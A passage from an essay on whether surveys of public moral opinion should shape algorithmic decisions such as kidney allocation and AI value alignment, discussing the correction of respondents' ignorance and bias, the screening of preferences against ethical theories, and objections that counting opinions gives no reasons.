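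1. Ask members of the public or experts to describe moral problems in some field.
2. Ask which features of those problems matter morally.
3. Edit the list, removing duplicates and adding features that people overlooked.
4. Write cases in which the features conflict.
5. Ask people which action is wrong in each case.
6. Fit a model to each person's answers.
7. Test and improve the models on new cases.

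The researchers would then correct the models for ignorance, confusion and bias. To measure ignorance, they would give people different amounts of information and compare the answers. In an invented example, 70 per cent of people who know nothing about the medical effects of drinking put a heavy drinker last, compared with 45 per cent of those who have read a full account. The software would use the 45 per cent, although most of the public never read the account.

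The researchers would test for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. If someone gives great weight to a feature only when the list has nine, the list's length may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it can be hard to tell confusion from a sensible response to context.

To reduce bias, they would leave features such as race out of the descriptions, as Freedman's team did. Because postcodes or other details might stand in for race, they would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients have the same chance of a kidney. That check requires data on race, which the software would use for nothing else.

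Marshall's example shows a limit of correcting for ignorance. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming his hypothesis. But someone who supports executions because murderers deserve to die may not change their mind because of any fact about deterrence or cost. Somebody also has to choose which information to provide, and accurate accounts of wrongful convictions and of victims' suffering could push people in opposite directions.

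Deciding what counts as a bias is harder still. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave this to the people whose judgements they correct. Most people agree that ignorance and prejudice spoil moral judgements, even if they notice these faults mainly in others, so removing them does not impose an outside standard. In the team's preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Respondents disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

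Asking respondents which features are relevant corrects a model for prejudices that people reject in principle and show in practice, but not for prejudices they endorse. In a society where nearly everyone believed that women were subordinate to men, most respondents would have listed sex as relevant, and the corrected model would have kept it. Where respondents disagree about a feature, the researchers would need a rule for when disagreement is small enough to call the feature a bias, and a majority rule would bring back the original problem.

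The two philosophers want a doctor to make the decision, and they do not assume that their method's corrected judgements are right. Their example is a surgeon who gets a call at three in the morning and has minutes to choose a recipient. A model of the judgements the surgeon would make when rested and better informed could support the choice or give a reason to stop and think. This use does not depend on line 4 of the hospital's argument, because the model provides evidence and the surgeon still decides what to do.

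### Testing opinions against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues let ethical theory overrule even well-informed opinion. Their procedure adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium to the opinions of a whole population. Researchers first check that the survey sample is representative, that respondents had time to think and that changes of wording do not alter the answers. Policymakers, ethicists and other experts then compare the preferences that pass these checks with the leading ethical theories. A preference gains support from each theory that agrees with it. They dismiss any preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Where reasonable theories disagree, public opinion carries much more weight.

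They apply this to three preferences from the Moral Machine and to one from another survey, in which people always favoured patients without disabilities.

| Public preference | Kantian equality | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare the young | Against | For | For, if the age gap is large | Needs more deliberation |
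| Spare women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Favour people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Only for very severe disabilities | Needs better evidence |

The last row shows that screening for bias can require an answer to the moral question itself. People who regard disability as a difference rather than a disadvantage would remove this preference at the start, as they would a racist one, while those who regard it as a disadvantage would keep it for discussion. Savulescu and colleagues note that most people, including doctors, are poor at predicting how they would feel if disabled, so some of the dispute is factual and better data on well-being could narrow it.

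Their screening of the Moral Machine was probably too lenient. They judged its results robust partly because people gave the same answers to the written and pictorial versions. But Bigman and Gray found that adding an option to treat people equally changed the results for gender, fitness and status. The procedure would have rejected the preference for women anyway, but it might not always catch a faulty question later on.

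The procedure also ends by counting theories instead of people. The Kantian objection to counting lives loses two to one. Savulescu and colleagues can add that only 2 of 109 people in another study would have tossed a coin between saving one life and saving five, but a panel with more theories could have produced a different score. They prefer theories that have survived decades of criticism among philosophers, but an expert panel in an earlier century would have relied on the theories respected at the time, which often shared the public's prejudices.

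In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare panels and referendums on the question of whether patients should bear responsibility for their own health. They argue that referendums seem legitimate because everyone votes directly, but often don't record the reasons behind the votes.

### A tally is not a reason

The philosopher John Harris rejects the use of such surveys altogether. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the Moral Machine "useless" and saying it is outrageous that mere preference might decide who lives. They reply that no ethical theory is generally accepted, and that theories also rest on intuitions. These are the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose answers also change with how a question is framed.

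That reply shows that philosophers are fallible, but it does not meet the demand for reasons. If the hospital tells B that heavy drinking would probably ruin the new kidney, B can produce a doctor's letter, but if it says that 81 per cent of people preferred A, B can contest only the arithmetic. Talat and colleagues similarly complained that nobody was accountable for Delphi's verdicts. Someone who treats the majority as evidence can answer that many people's agreement suggests that good reasons exist, even if the survey did not record them. But then the hospital should find those reasons and give them to B.

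Numbers can also seem more authoritative than they are. The historian Theodore Porter, in IAI's *Trust in numbers*, describes trust in them as a more or less conscious decision to "put aside complications in order to reduce ambiguity". The 81 per cent leaves out, for example, that some respondents might have preferred to toss a coin and that the sample consisted of people doing paid online tasks. A patient who sees only the percentage cannot know this and may mistake an uncertain judgement for a measurement.

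Philosophers have extended these doubts to the training of language models. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training with a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods provides enough evidence that a controversial answer is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

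### Developers who count nobody

Defenders of indicators can answer that a developer who counts nobody's opinion still makes a moral choice. Kidney allocation software without survey weights chooses between tied patients based on arbitrary details of its code, and the hospital would have to give patient B an explanation that is no better. Robinson calls such decisions "morally risky design choices" and argues that no designer can avoid them.

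Baum and Slavkovik use the same point to argue against counting. In their view, combining people's opinions "merely relocates" the moral decisions, often out of sight, to the choice of respondents, the weighing of their answers and the rule for combining them. Their example is software that must decide whether to remove the well-known wartime photograph of a naked girl after a napalm attack. Removing it respects a norm that protects children but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it violates that norm but preserves the document and public access to it. The result depends on which rule someone chooses. If the software counts the points in favour of each option, keeping the photograph wins by two to one. If any point against an option rules it out, neither option is allowed.

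So all developers take a moral position, but it does not follow that a position based on counting opinions is better than one based on reasoning. Developers can also decline to automate a decision, and Robinson gives the launch of nuclear missiles as an obvious candidate for this.

The public seems to object most to leaving the choice to developers. In an online survey from before the release of ChatGPT, 1,000 Americans considered a very capable AI system working as a personal assistant, a government adviser or a robot employee. They rated five ways of choosing its instructions, both for how the system should work and for how far they would trust it. Letting the company choose did very badly in every role, especially on trust, which fits the low trust in AI companies that Anthropic's later poll found. Following the users' own values did well except for the government adviser. The best-rated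 instruction told the system to think through many possible outcomes and do what it believed best for society.

These ratings only weakly support that instruction, because few people would vote against the best outcome for society, and the survey described the systems as extremely intelligent and good at following the intent of their instructions. They support the use of indicators even less, because one of the five options was to ask a wide range of people what they prefer, and participants gave their highest ratings to an instruction that relies on the machine's own reasoning. A developer who wanted to follow public opinion about procedures would therefore have some reason not to decide by counting opinions.
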